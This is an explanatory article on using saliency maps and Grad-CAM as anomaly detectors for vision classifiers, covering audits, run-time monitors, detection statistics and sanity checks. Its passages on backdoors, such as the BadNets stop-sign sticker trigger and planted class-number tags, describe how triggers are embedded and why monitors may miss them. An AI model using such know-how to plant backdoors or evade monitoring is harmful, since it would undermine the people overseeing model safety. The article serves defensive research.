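# Can saliency maps and Grad-CAM serve as anomaly detectors for vision models?

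## What attribution maps show and what they would have to detect

An attribution map scores how much each pixel or region of an image influenced one output of a vision model. Drawn as a heatmap, it can show a doctor which part of a retinal photograph drove a predicted diagnosis. Researchers devised these maps as explanations for people, but some have since fed them to a second program that flags any map unlike those a sound model or prediction usually gives. The problems this program could catch depend on what the scores measure, which varies by method.

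### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. An image classifier takes these numbers and returns a score for each class. Most of the methods below were developed for convolutional neural networks, which compute the scores in layers. The first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid whose values are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can detect larger and more complex patterns, such as parts of an object. Between layers, most networks apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer combines the resulting values into class scores. The score of class $c$ on image $x$ is written $S_c(x)$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.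 The softmax function can turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes, one per pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that value alone changes slightly. If the slope is 3, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A negative slope means that raising the value lowers the score. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass from the score to the image.

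Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain why gradients might measure importance. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it very near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it can't be relied on to predict how far the score for "horse" would fall if a whole region of the image were removed.

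### Five ways to make a map

Plain saliency uses the gradient as it comes. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest slope, regardless of sign, among the three colour channels $k$:

$$M_{ij}=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

Taking the absolute value means that a pixel which pushes the score up and one which pushes it down look the same.

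Saliency maps tend to be speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the speckle comes from slopes that fluctuate sharply between images no human could tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting gradients:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\Big(x+\varepsilon_t\Big),\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

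The user picks the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the image's value range gave the clearest maps, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth for a correct map, so their comparison shows only that the maps look sharper. Whether the maps are also more stable under input noise would have to be measured separately.

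Integrated Gradients deals with another weakness of the slope, saturation. A feature may matter a great deal to a score that has already levelled off, and then the slope is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. This function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their method therefore starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, moves in a straight line to the real image, and adds up the slopes along the way:

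$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is ½ and the distance travelled is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of it. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero for a pure black pixel, so the map would stay blank on a fault that appears as a pure black mark, even if the whole prediction depended on it.

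Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Let $f$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and $R$ the signal that arrives at the same ReLU on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation lets $R$ through if $f$ was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also require $R$ to be positive:

$$R_{\text{ordinary}}=\mathbf 1(f>0)\,R,\qquad R_{\text{guided}}=\mathbf 1(f>0)\,\mathbf 1(R>0)\,R$$

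Here $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With $f=2$ and $R=-3$, the ordinary rule passes on −3 and the guided rule passes on 0. The guided maps are crisp, but they are not gradients of anything the network computes, and Springenberg and colleagues call them "imputed". They can also be nearly the same for different classes.

That last complaint comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, who wanted a map that would mark the cat when asked about "cat" and the dog when asked about "dog". Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, normally the last one, where feature maps still keep track of position but already respond to things like object parts. It averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and drops the negatives:

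$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. The score $S_c$ is the one before softmax.

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Take a layer with only two feature maps, of two by two cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

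Suppose backpropagation returns these gradients of the class score:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first four gradients average 0.5 and the second four average −1, so the pattern in $A^1$ counts for the class and the pattern in $A^2$ counts against it. Weighting and adding gives

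$$0.5\,A^1-1\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The finished map marks the top left quarter of the image most strongly and the bottom right quarter half as much. Averaging and the ReLU both discarded information. The gradient in the bottom left cell of $A^2$ was 0, so a small change there would not have affected the score, yet the cell received −1 because averaging gives the whole feature map one weight. The ReLU then turned both −2 and −1 into 0, which makes evidence against a class indistinguishable from irrelevant background. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values on purpose, because those pixels probably belong to other objects and keeping them makes the maps worse at locating the chosen class.

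Real Grad-CAM maps are coarse too. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues studied they had 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the picture. On an image 224 pixels wide, one cell spans 16 pixels. A cue of three or four pixels can brighten its neighbourhood, but the map cannot outline it. (Multiplying a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map gives finer detail, a combination known as Guided Grad-CAM.)

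*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes another family of methods, which mask parts of the image to see how the output changes instead of using gradients. These methods require more computation. Selvaraju and colleagues compared attribution maps against masking results on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the image's regions. Both figures are low, so two reasonable measurements of influence on the same prediction can rank the regions quite differently.

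### Why an unusual map might betray a fault

Power companies photograph the insulators on their lines from drones and can use a classifier to sort the pictures into healthy and damaged. *Automated Processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence Outputs in Deep Learning Models* (Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of an insulator shell with flashover damage, the marks that an electric discharge leaves on the surface. The classifier labelled it correctly, but the damage was barely visible under strong reflections, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the ID tag printed on the shell. A count of errors would have scored this as a success. The only sign of a problem was that the map differed from those of other flashover pictures, where the bright area usually lay on the damage.

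The tag is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for a decision rule built on such a cue, which performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Others call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

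Maps have exposed shortcuts that classifiers use. In a well-known benchmark, many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, which neither organisers nor participants noticed for years. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an explanation of a single test image can, in the extreme case, reveal that a classifier focuses on the tag. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine pictures of each. It did well on other search-engine pictures but reached only 82% accuracy on their test set, and Grad-CAM showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. Men made up 78% of the doctor pictures, and women made up 93% of the nurse pictures. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, accuracy rose to 90%.

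In both of these cases, a person looked at the map and could draw on outside knowledge, such as the fact that a copyright tag is not part of a horse. An automatic detector has only an anomaly score, which measures how far a map lies from the maps expected in normal operation. This works for the insulator as long as most flashover maps highlight the damage. It would work badly for the horses if the tag were common enough, because a map centred on the tag would then be typical for "horse", and the map with the anomalous score might come from a picture in which the classifier used the animal.

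A model that relies on a shortcut can make a mistake because the shortcut feature is missing, and an attribution map cannot highlight a feature that isn't in the image. Bacha and George trained a classifier to separate sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. On test pictures without the square, the model often labelled sheep as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, although the missing square caused the mistake.

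When an unusual map does appear, it is also ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that it is hard to distinguish a model's misbehaviour from that of the attribution method, and the saturation example shows how a method can fail even when nothing is wrong with the function.

### Two jobs: auditing a model and monitoring its predictions

A detector built on attribution maps can audit a whole model or monitor its predictions at run time. An audit, which can take place before the model is put to use, checks whether the model differs in a worrying way from normally trained models. The auditor runs the same images through the suspect model and a set of these reference models, makes a map for each, and checks whether the suspect's maps are further from the reference maps than the reference maps are from one another. A run-time monitor checks each new image once the model is in service. It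 compares the map of the prediction with maps of earlier predictions that proved correct, and flags the image for human review if the distance is too great. Harmless variation comes from differences between training runs in an audit, where the images are fixed, and from differences between images in a monitor, where the model is fixed.

An audit should catch shortcuts, backdoors and gaps in the training data, all of which can go unnoticed when test results are good. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) built models that illustrate this in *Auditing Visualizations*, to test whether audits could catch such flaws. To plant a shortcut, they printed the class number in the bottom right corner of training images. Accuracy on ordinary validation images dropped sharply when every training image had the number, but hardly at all when only a small fraction did. To create a gap, they removed every image of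 one class, such as backpacks. Accuracy on backpacks fell to zero, but overall accuracy hardly changed because the dataset has a thousand classes. Another model, trained on images with blurred faces, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy overall but much more on a few classes such as "harmonica", an instrument that people hold to their mouths.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the danger for customers who pay someone else to train their network. Its backdoored street-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign bore a special sticker, yet a backdoored network can match the best available ones on the customer's own validation data. The backdoor could even survive retraining for a new task, where the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average. *Backdoor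 Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes other attacks that alter a few pixels, change the image in ways people cannot see, or use a second model to generate the trigger. An auditor usually does not have the trigger, so the audit has to find some trace of the backdoor in maps of clean images, on which the model may behave normally in every respect. A monitor has an easier task because the trigger is in the image when the attack happens.

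The most common fault a monitor must detect is a misclassified image. The monitor has no correct label to check against, so it has to detect the error from the map. But a wrong prediction can rest on a region that looks sensible. Selvaraju and colleagues examined a standard network's mistakes and found that predictions that seemed unreasonable often had reasonable explanations, in some cases because the image was ambiguous. The maps for such mistakes would give little reason to flag them.

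Unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, images differ from those the model saw in training. The two main forms in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) are covariate shift, in which the features of the input change, and semantic shift, in which new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a system whose performance may drop when it sees familiar objects at night, and of one that encounters a bicycle without having learned that category. The familiar objects still have a correct label at night, but no label on the model's list fits the bicycle, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that the model should then make no prediction. A monitor that only looks for likely errors should therefore stop every image of a bicycle, but could reasonably let through a night-time image that is easy to classify.

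An attacker makes an adversarial image by changing the pixels so slightly that people see no difference but the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* counts such images as a kind of covariate shift. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still located both animals. They presented this as a strength of the method, and it may be one for an explanation, but a detector needs the map to change. Their test doesn't show whether a monitor's map would have changed, because a monitor normally draws the map for the predicted class, here "airliner", and they drew maps for the two animals.

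### An abnormal object is a different problem

Factories also use heatmaps to find defects. For example, a classifier learns to recognise scratched casings, and the map shows the inspector where the scratch is. The object is abnormal, but the model is working correctly, and a bright spot on the scratch is evidence of that. Because "anomaly" can refer to an abnormal object or an abnormal model, it is easy to mistake success at detecting one for success at detecting the other. A method can outline scratches very well and still give no sign that a model has a backdoor.

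In the insulator example, the monitor should pass a picture of a damaged shell if the map lies on the damage, because the map is normal even though the object is not. If the map lies on the ID tag, the monitor should flag the picture, whatever the state of the shell. Models trained to detect abnormal objects also pick up shortcuts, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes, so a defect detector that responds to a label on the casing would need its own monitor.

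## How stable a map must be for a detector to work

A fault in a model can change its attribution maps, but so can a new random seed, a different camera angle or a little sensor noise. A detector can distinguish faults from these normal variations only if faults change the map much more. A map that varies a lot among normal cases can therefore still be useful if the changes caused by faults are much larger. Stability alone is not enough, because a detector can't use a map that faults barely change.

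Dividing the shift by the variation turns this requirement into a number. Let $\mu_n$ be the average anomaly score of normal cases, $\mu_a$ the average score of abnormal ones, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the normal scores, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The gap is then

$$g=\frac{\mu_a-\mu_n}{\sigma}$$

### Which variation counts

In a whole-model audit, the noise floor is seed variation, the difference between models trained identically except for their random seed. It can be high even when accuracy hardly varies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In a typical set, accuracy averaged 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Yet for up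 to about half of the test images, at least two networks with nearly equal accuracy predicted different classes. This affects map comparisons because Denain and Steinhardt draw each model's map for the class it predicts. If one reference model predicts "cat" and another "dog", their maps explain different scores, and the distance between the maps grows even though neither model is faulty. An auditor can avoid this by drawing every map for the same class, but some maps then explain a class that their model did not predict.

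Reference models that differ only in their random seeds also give an auditor the narrowest possible baseline for normal variation between maps. A candidate model from another developer may have a different architecture or training schedule, and this baseline would make those harmless differences look like a fault.

In a run-time monitor, input noise adds to the variation in anomaly scores between normal images. If the two sources are independent, their variances add. For example, if differences between images alone give the scores a standard deviation of 0.10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises the total only to about 0.11, and it takes noise of about 0.17 to double the total to 0.20. Seed variation affects a monitor only when the owner retrains the model, because the stored maps and threshold then come from the old network.

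### Scoring a candidate against reference models

Denain and Steinhardt put the shift and the noise floor into one formula. Let $z$ be the candidate's map of an image, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the reference models' maps of the same image, and $d$ a distance between two maps. The anomaly score is

$$A=\frac{D_{\text{cand}}}{D_{\text{ref}}},\qquad D_{\text{cand}}=\frac{d(z,z_1)+\dots+d(z,z_n)}{n},\qquad D_{\text{ref}}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}d(z_i,z_j)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

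Here $D_{\text{cand}}$ is the mean distance from the candidate to the references, and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean distance among the references. A normal candidate should score about 1.

For example, three references with pairwise distances of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.22 have a mean distance of 0.22. A candidate at distances of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.33 from them has a mean of 0.33, so it scores 0.33/0.22 = 1.5. If the references were twice as far apart, the same candidate would score 0.75 and look ordinary.

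Whether the candidate's score of 1.5 is high depends on how far normal models' scores vary from 1. To measure this, the auditor scores each reference model against the other two. The first reference is on average 0.22 from the other two, which are 0.22 apart, so it scores 0.22/0.22 = 1.00. The second scores 0.21/0.24 = 0.88 and the third 0.23/0.20 = 1.15, so the candidate scores higher than all three.

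When scoring a reference model, the auditor must leave that model out of the references it is compared with. Otherwise the average would include the model's distance to itself, which is zero, and the three scores would drop to 0.67, 0.64 and 0.70. A new normal model has no such zero in its average and would still score about 1, so the auditor would flag it. With 12 references the error is smaller, since their average score falls only from about 1 to 11/12, or 0.92. But Denain and Steinhardt average every model's score over 50 images, which evens out the quirks of single images and can bring the normal models' scores so close together that an 8% error is enough to get a new normal model flagged.

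Their rule flags a candidate that scores above all 12 references. A normal candidate is a thirteenth model of the same kind, and each of the 13 is equally likely to score highest, so the rule flags a normal candidate 1 time in 13, or 7.7% of the time. With leave-one-out scoring this figure is approximate, because the candidate is compared with 12 models and each reference with only 11. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, describe significance levels obtained by reusing data this way as heuristic approximations. Scoring each of the 13 models against the other 12 makes the figure exact, because all 13 are then scored the same way.

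With $n$ references, the lowest false alarm rate this rule can achieve is $1/(n+1)$. A 5% rate takes 19 references and a 1% rate takes 99, and each reference requires a full training run. Trying several attribution methods raises the false alarm rate. If an auditor uses five methods and acts on any alarm, a normal candidate has about a 33% chance of being flagged, assuming the methods err independently.

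### A monitor in numbers

Suppose the anomaly scores of normal images average 1.00, those of faulty predictions average 1.20, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The gap between the averages is then 2 standard deviations. The AUROC, a common summary of such a detector, is the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. Here, the abnormal score minus the normal score averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times0.10=0.14$, so it is positive about 92% of the time and the AUROC is 0.92. If noise doubles both standard deviations, the gap shrinks to 1 and the AUROC to 0.76, even though faults still raise the average score by 0.20.

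An AUROC measured on few images is uncertain. Denain and Steinhardt used 40 normal and 40 abnormal images, and they treat any AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 as indistinguishable from chance.

The AUROC covers every possible threshold, whereas a monitor in service has one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, list a more practical measure, the share of bad inputs caught when the monitor accepts 95% of the good ones. For bell curves of equal width, both measures follow from the gap:

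| Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | Faults caught at 5% false alarms | Faults caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |

An AUROC of 0.92 sounds strong, but at a 5% false alarm rate this monitor misses more than a third of the faults.

Real scores seldom follow a neat bell curve, so it is safer to take the threshold from data. Conformal anomaly detection, which Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain step by step, does this by ranking. The operator sets aside normal images that played no part in training the model or building the monitor, and computes their anomaly scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$. A new image with score $S$ gets the p-value

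$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:S_i\ge S\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the set-aside images that score at least as high. With 999 of them and a tolerated false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor flags an image if at most 49 score as high as it does. The probability of flagging a normal image is then at most 5%, however poor the anomaly score may be. A poor score costs detections instead.

The guarantee requires the new normal image and the set-aside ones to be exchangeable, as if they had all been shuffled together. Successive video frames and a degrading camera both break this condition. In the example above, the 5% threshold is a score of 1.16. If noise later doubles the spread and the threshold stays the same, false alarms rise from 5% to about 21%. Retraining can also increase false alarms. If a new seed raised the average normal score by one standard deviation, the rate at the old threshold would rise from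 5% to about 26%. Resetting the threshold with fresh normal images from the current camera and model returns the false-alarm rate to 5% but doesn't restore lost detections. After the noise has doubled, a correctly reset monitor catches 26% of faults, down from 64%.

### When faults are rare

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when abnormal images are rare. If 1% of 10,000 images are abnormal, a monitor that catches 90% of them with a 5% false alarm rate flags 90 abnormal images and 495 normal ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. Catching every abnormal image would raise that share only to 17%, so any large improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate must fall to 0.9%, which requires a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations between normal and abnormal scores under the bell-curve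 assumption.

Faults can be far rarer than 1%. A credit card benchmark in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) has 492 outliers and 284,315 normal records. The same monitor would raise about 14,700 flags on it, of which 3% would be real. The AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common the anomalies are. Ferreira and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when one class is much larger than the other. Precision is the share of flags that are real, and recall is the share of faults caught.

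Operators who check images in batches can limit the share of false flags with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of $m$ images, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is no more than $k\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share, and flags the images up to that point. Flagging 100 of 10,000 images with $\alpha=0.2$ requires the hundredth-smallest p-value to be 0.002 or lower. With $n$ set-aside images, no p-value can fall below $1/(n+1)$, so this takes at least 499 of them. Hennhöfer and colleagues ran the procedure on a table of measurements with the same 20% target. The detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false. A monitor that must decide on each image as it arrives needs a sequential version, which tends to be more conservative and so catches fewer anomalies.

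### Choosing a distance between maps

All these scores depend on the distance $d$, and two reasonable choices of $d$ can disagree about the same pair of maps. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. SHAP scores each input feature by its average effect across many combinations of features, and in practice it relies on random sampling. Hwang and colleagues reran it on tables of personal data with the model and the input unchanged. For each distance, they set a benchmark using randomly generated explanations. On one credit data set, the Euclidean distance between runs practically never exceeded its benchmark, but the change in the top three features exceeded its benchmark in 10 to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. If the top two features score 0.30 and 0.29, a tiny change in the scores can swap them, which changes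 the top feature but leaves the Euclidean distance near zero.

Spearman's rank correlation is a common way to compare two saliency maps of an image. It ranks all pixels in each map by importance and compares the two rankings, giving 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The comparison includes thousands of background pixels whose order may be little more than noise. The result also depends on how negative values are treated. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed the correlation with and without absolute values, and for Integrated Gradients one version showed strong similarity where the other showed none.

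Top-k overlap ignores the background. If $I_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ most important pixels in map $A$, the overlap with map $B$ is

$$\frac{|I_k(A)\cap I_k(B)|}{k}$$

Two random maps of $N$ pixels share on average $k/N$ of their top $k$ pixels, so a 25% overlap is no better than chance for the top quarter of an image but well above chance for the top 2%. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, compared the top 1,000 pixels before and after randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The prediction stayed the same, but the average overlap fell below 30% for all three attribution methods they tried. Chance would give about 2% on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the maps were still related, though most of the top pixels were new. Top-k overlap can also exaggerate a change, since it may drop to zero when a bright spot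 moves by a few pixels, even if a person sees nearly the same map. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in a map's centre of mass best matched the change people perceive.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches at the same position in both maps:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\,m_A m_B+\epsilon_1}{m_A^2+m_B^2+\epsilon_1}\cdot\frac{2c+\epsilon_2}{v_A+v_B+\epsilon_2}$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance within a patch, $c$ is the covariance between the two patches, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small constants. If both variances are 0.04 and the covariance is 0.03, the second factor is about 0.75. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the factor drops almost to 0. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM when negative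 covariance is excluded. With a noisy attribution method, SSIM will therefore show a large difference between almost any two models. The denominator of the anomaly score protects an audit from this error, because the noise also increases the differences between the reference maps.

Denain and Steinhardt measured the distance between maps with LPIPS, which passes both maps through an image-recognition network and compares the features inside it. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well, but a small bright spot on a printed tag may matter more to an auditor looking for faults than its share of the picture suggests. The result can also depend on which network LPIPS uses. With guided backpropagation maps, their audit caught four of six backdoored models when LPIPS used AlexNet, one when it used VGG and five when it used SqueezeNet. With Grad-CAM maps, it caught three with each network.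 An auditor who picks the distance after seeing the results can therefore make a method look much better than it is.

Saliency values can differ in scale between networks, so scale needs checking before any of these comparisons. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, had to multiply a summary of Integrated Gradients values by 10 for one network and by 0.1 for a smaller one to bring the two into the same range. A threshold set on one network's raw values would not have worked for the other. Rank correlation and top-k overlap avoid this problem because they use only how the pixels rank by value.

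Pixel-by-pixel distances suit an audit, where all models receive the same image. A monitor compares maps of different images, and flashover damage may be at the top of one insulator and at the bottom of the next, so two normal maps can have none of their brightest pixels in common. Unless the camera always frames the object the same way, a monitor needs properties that don't depend on position, such as how concentrated the map is or whether its bright area lies on the object.

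### Stable maps that carry no information

An edge detector marks the places where brightness changes abruptly. Adebayo and colleagues showed that its output can look much like a saliency map, even though it uses neither the model nor the training data. In an audit, it would produce the same map of a given image for every model. The distances between maps would all be zero, which would remove the variation between seeds but also make a faulty candidate impossible to detect.

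The same edge map could mislead someone testing a monitor. A blurred photograph has unusually few edges, so a monitor built on edge maps might flag blurred images quite reliably without any information about the model. A fair test therefore runs the same detector on attribution maps and on either edge maps or the images themselves, then compares the results.

Hwang and colleagues found that one variant of SHAP gives nearly the same explanation on every run but can still be inaccurate. The variant replaces the background data with a few cluster centres. For a decision tree, its top three features differed from those calculated on the full data by more than the random benchmark in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random sampling. Using cluster centres changes the quantity that the method estimates, and the runs agree because they all estimate this changed quantity.

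Instability can be useful evidence. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map may be correct both before and after a small change to the image; if the two maps differ, the network's sensitivity has changed. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that perturb each input slightly and reject it if the network's output changes too much, on the hypothesis that outputs for valid inputs should stay steady. Developers use these monitors mostly against adversarial images, and each check requires several extra passes through the network. A detector of triggers or adversarial images can apply the same test to the map, using the amount the map changes as the anomaly score. For this to work, that amount must be small and similar across normal images. Plain gradient maps are poorly suited to this. In the test by Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise replaced more than 70% of the top pixels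 on ordinary, correctly classified photographs, so an attacked image would be hard to distinguish by how much its map changes.

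## Choosing a method and checking that its map depends on the model

Some popular attribution methods produce maps that depend on the model hardly more than an edge detector's output does. Adebayo and colleagues devised two checks for this. Both replace the trained model with one that has learned nothing useful and measure how much the map changes. If the map barely changes, it seems unlikely to change in response to a backdoor or a shortcut.

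### Randomizing the weights

The parameter-randomization check needs one trained network and a few images. The tester draws a map of each image, replaces learned weights with random numbers, and draws the map again. In the cascading version, the tester starts at the last layer and works back toward the input until no learned weights remain. Another version randomizes only one layer, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. After each step, the tester compares the new map with the original, for example by rank correlation or SSIM.

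Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascading version in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, even when every weight was random.

Grad-CAM passed, but by SSIM its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be partly an artifact of SSIM. The ReLU can leave large areas of a Grad-CAM map at zero, and where both maps are zero, the constants in the SSIM formula produce a perfect score of 1.

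For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how negative values were treated. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by $(x_i-x'_i)$, which is the pixel's brightness when the baseline is black. If a bright pixel of 0.9 and a dark one of 0.1 have average slopes of 2 and −3, their attributions are 1.8 and −0.3. If randomization changes the slopes to −3 and 2, the attributions become −2.7 and 0.2. Both signs have flipped, but the bright pixel still has by far the larger absolute value.

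Even a plain gradient map can show the outlines of objects when the network's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this for a network with one convolutional layer of 3 by 3 filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active ReLUs changes, and the gradient changes with it, whatever the filter's weights are.

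### Randomizing the labels

In the label-randomization check, the tester trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more separate areas. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which a viewer could easily take for a sensible explanation. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed the checks.

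This check requires a full training run, but it is closer to an auditor's problem than a test with random weights is, because both networks fit their training data and differ only in what they learned from it.

### Can a sound method fail?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a sanity check. Each picture in the digit benchmark contains a single digit on a blank background. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to it because the picture contains nothing else. Their maps may therefore look alike and both be correct.

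They designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to distinguish cut digits from whole ones. The network's guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit pictures and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

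They also joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled each pair using only the photograph from a chosen group of classes. After training on these pairs, a network reached 77% accuracy, and its maps marked only the espresso. Before this training, its maps marked both halves.

Their evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but an auditor can reuse the design. To test whether a method would reveal reliance on printed tags, the auditor could train one network to read the tag and another to recognise the object, then compare the two networks' maps of the same pictures. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on the new tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods.

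Binder and colleagues object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network is randomized. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each map with blurred copies, and measured how far the prediction score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse under randomization. Noise explains part of the conflict between the two tests, because it lowers the similarity between any two maps. The rest comes from randomizing the network from the top, which leaves much of its behaviour intact.

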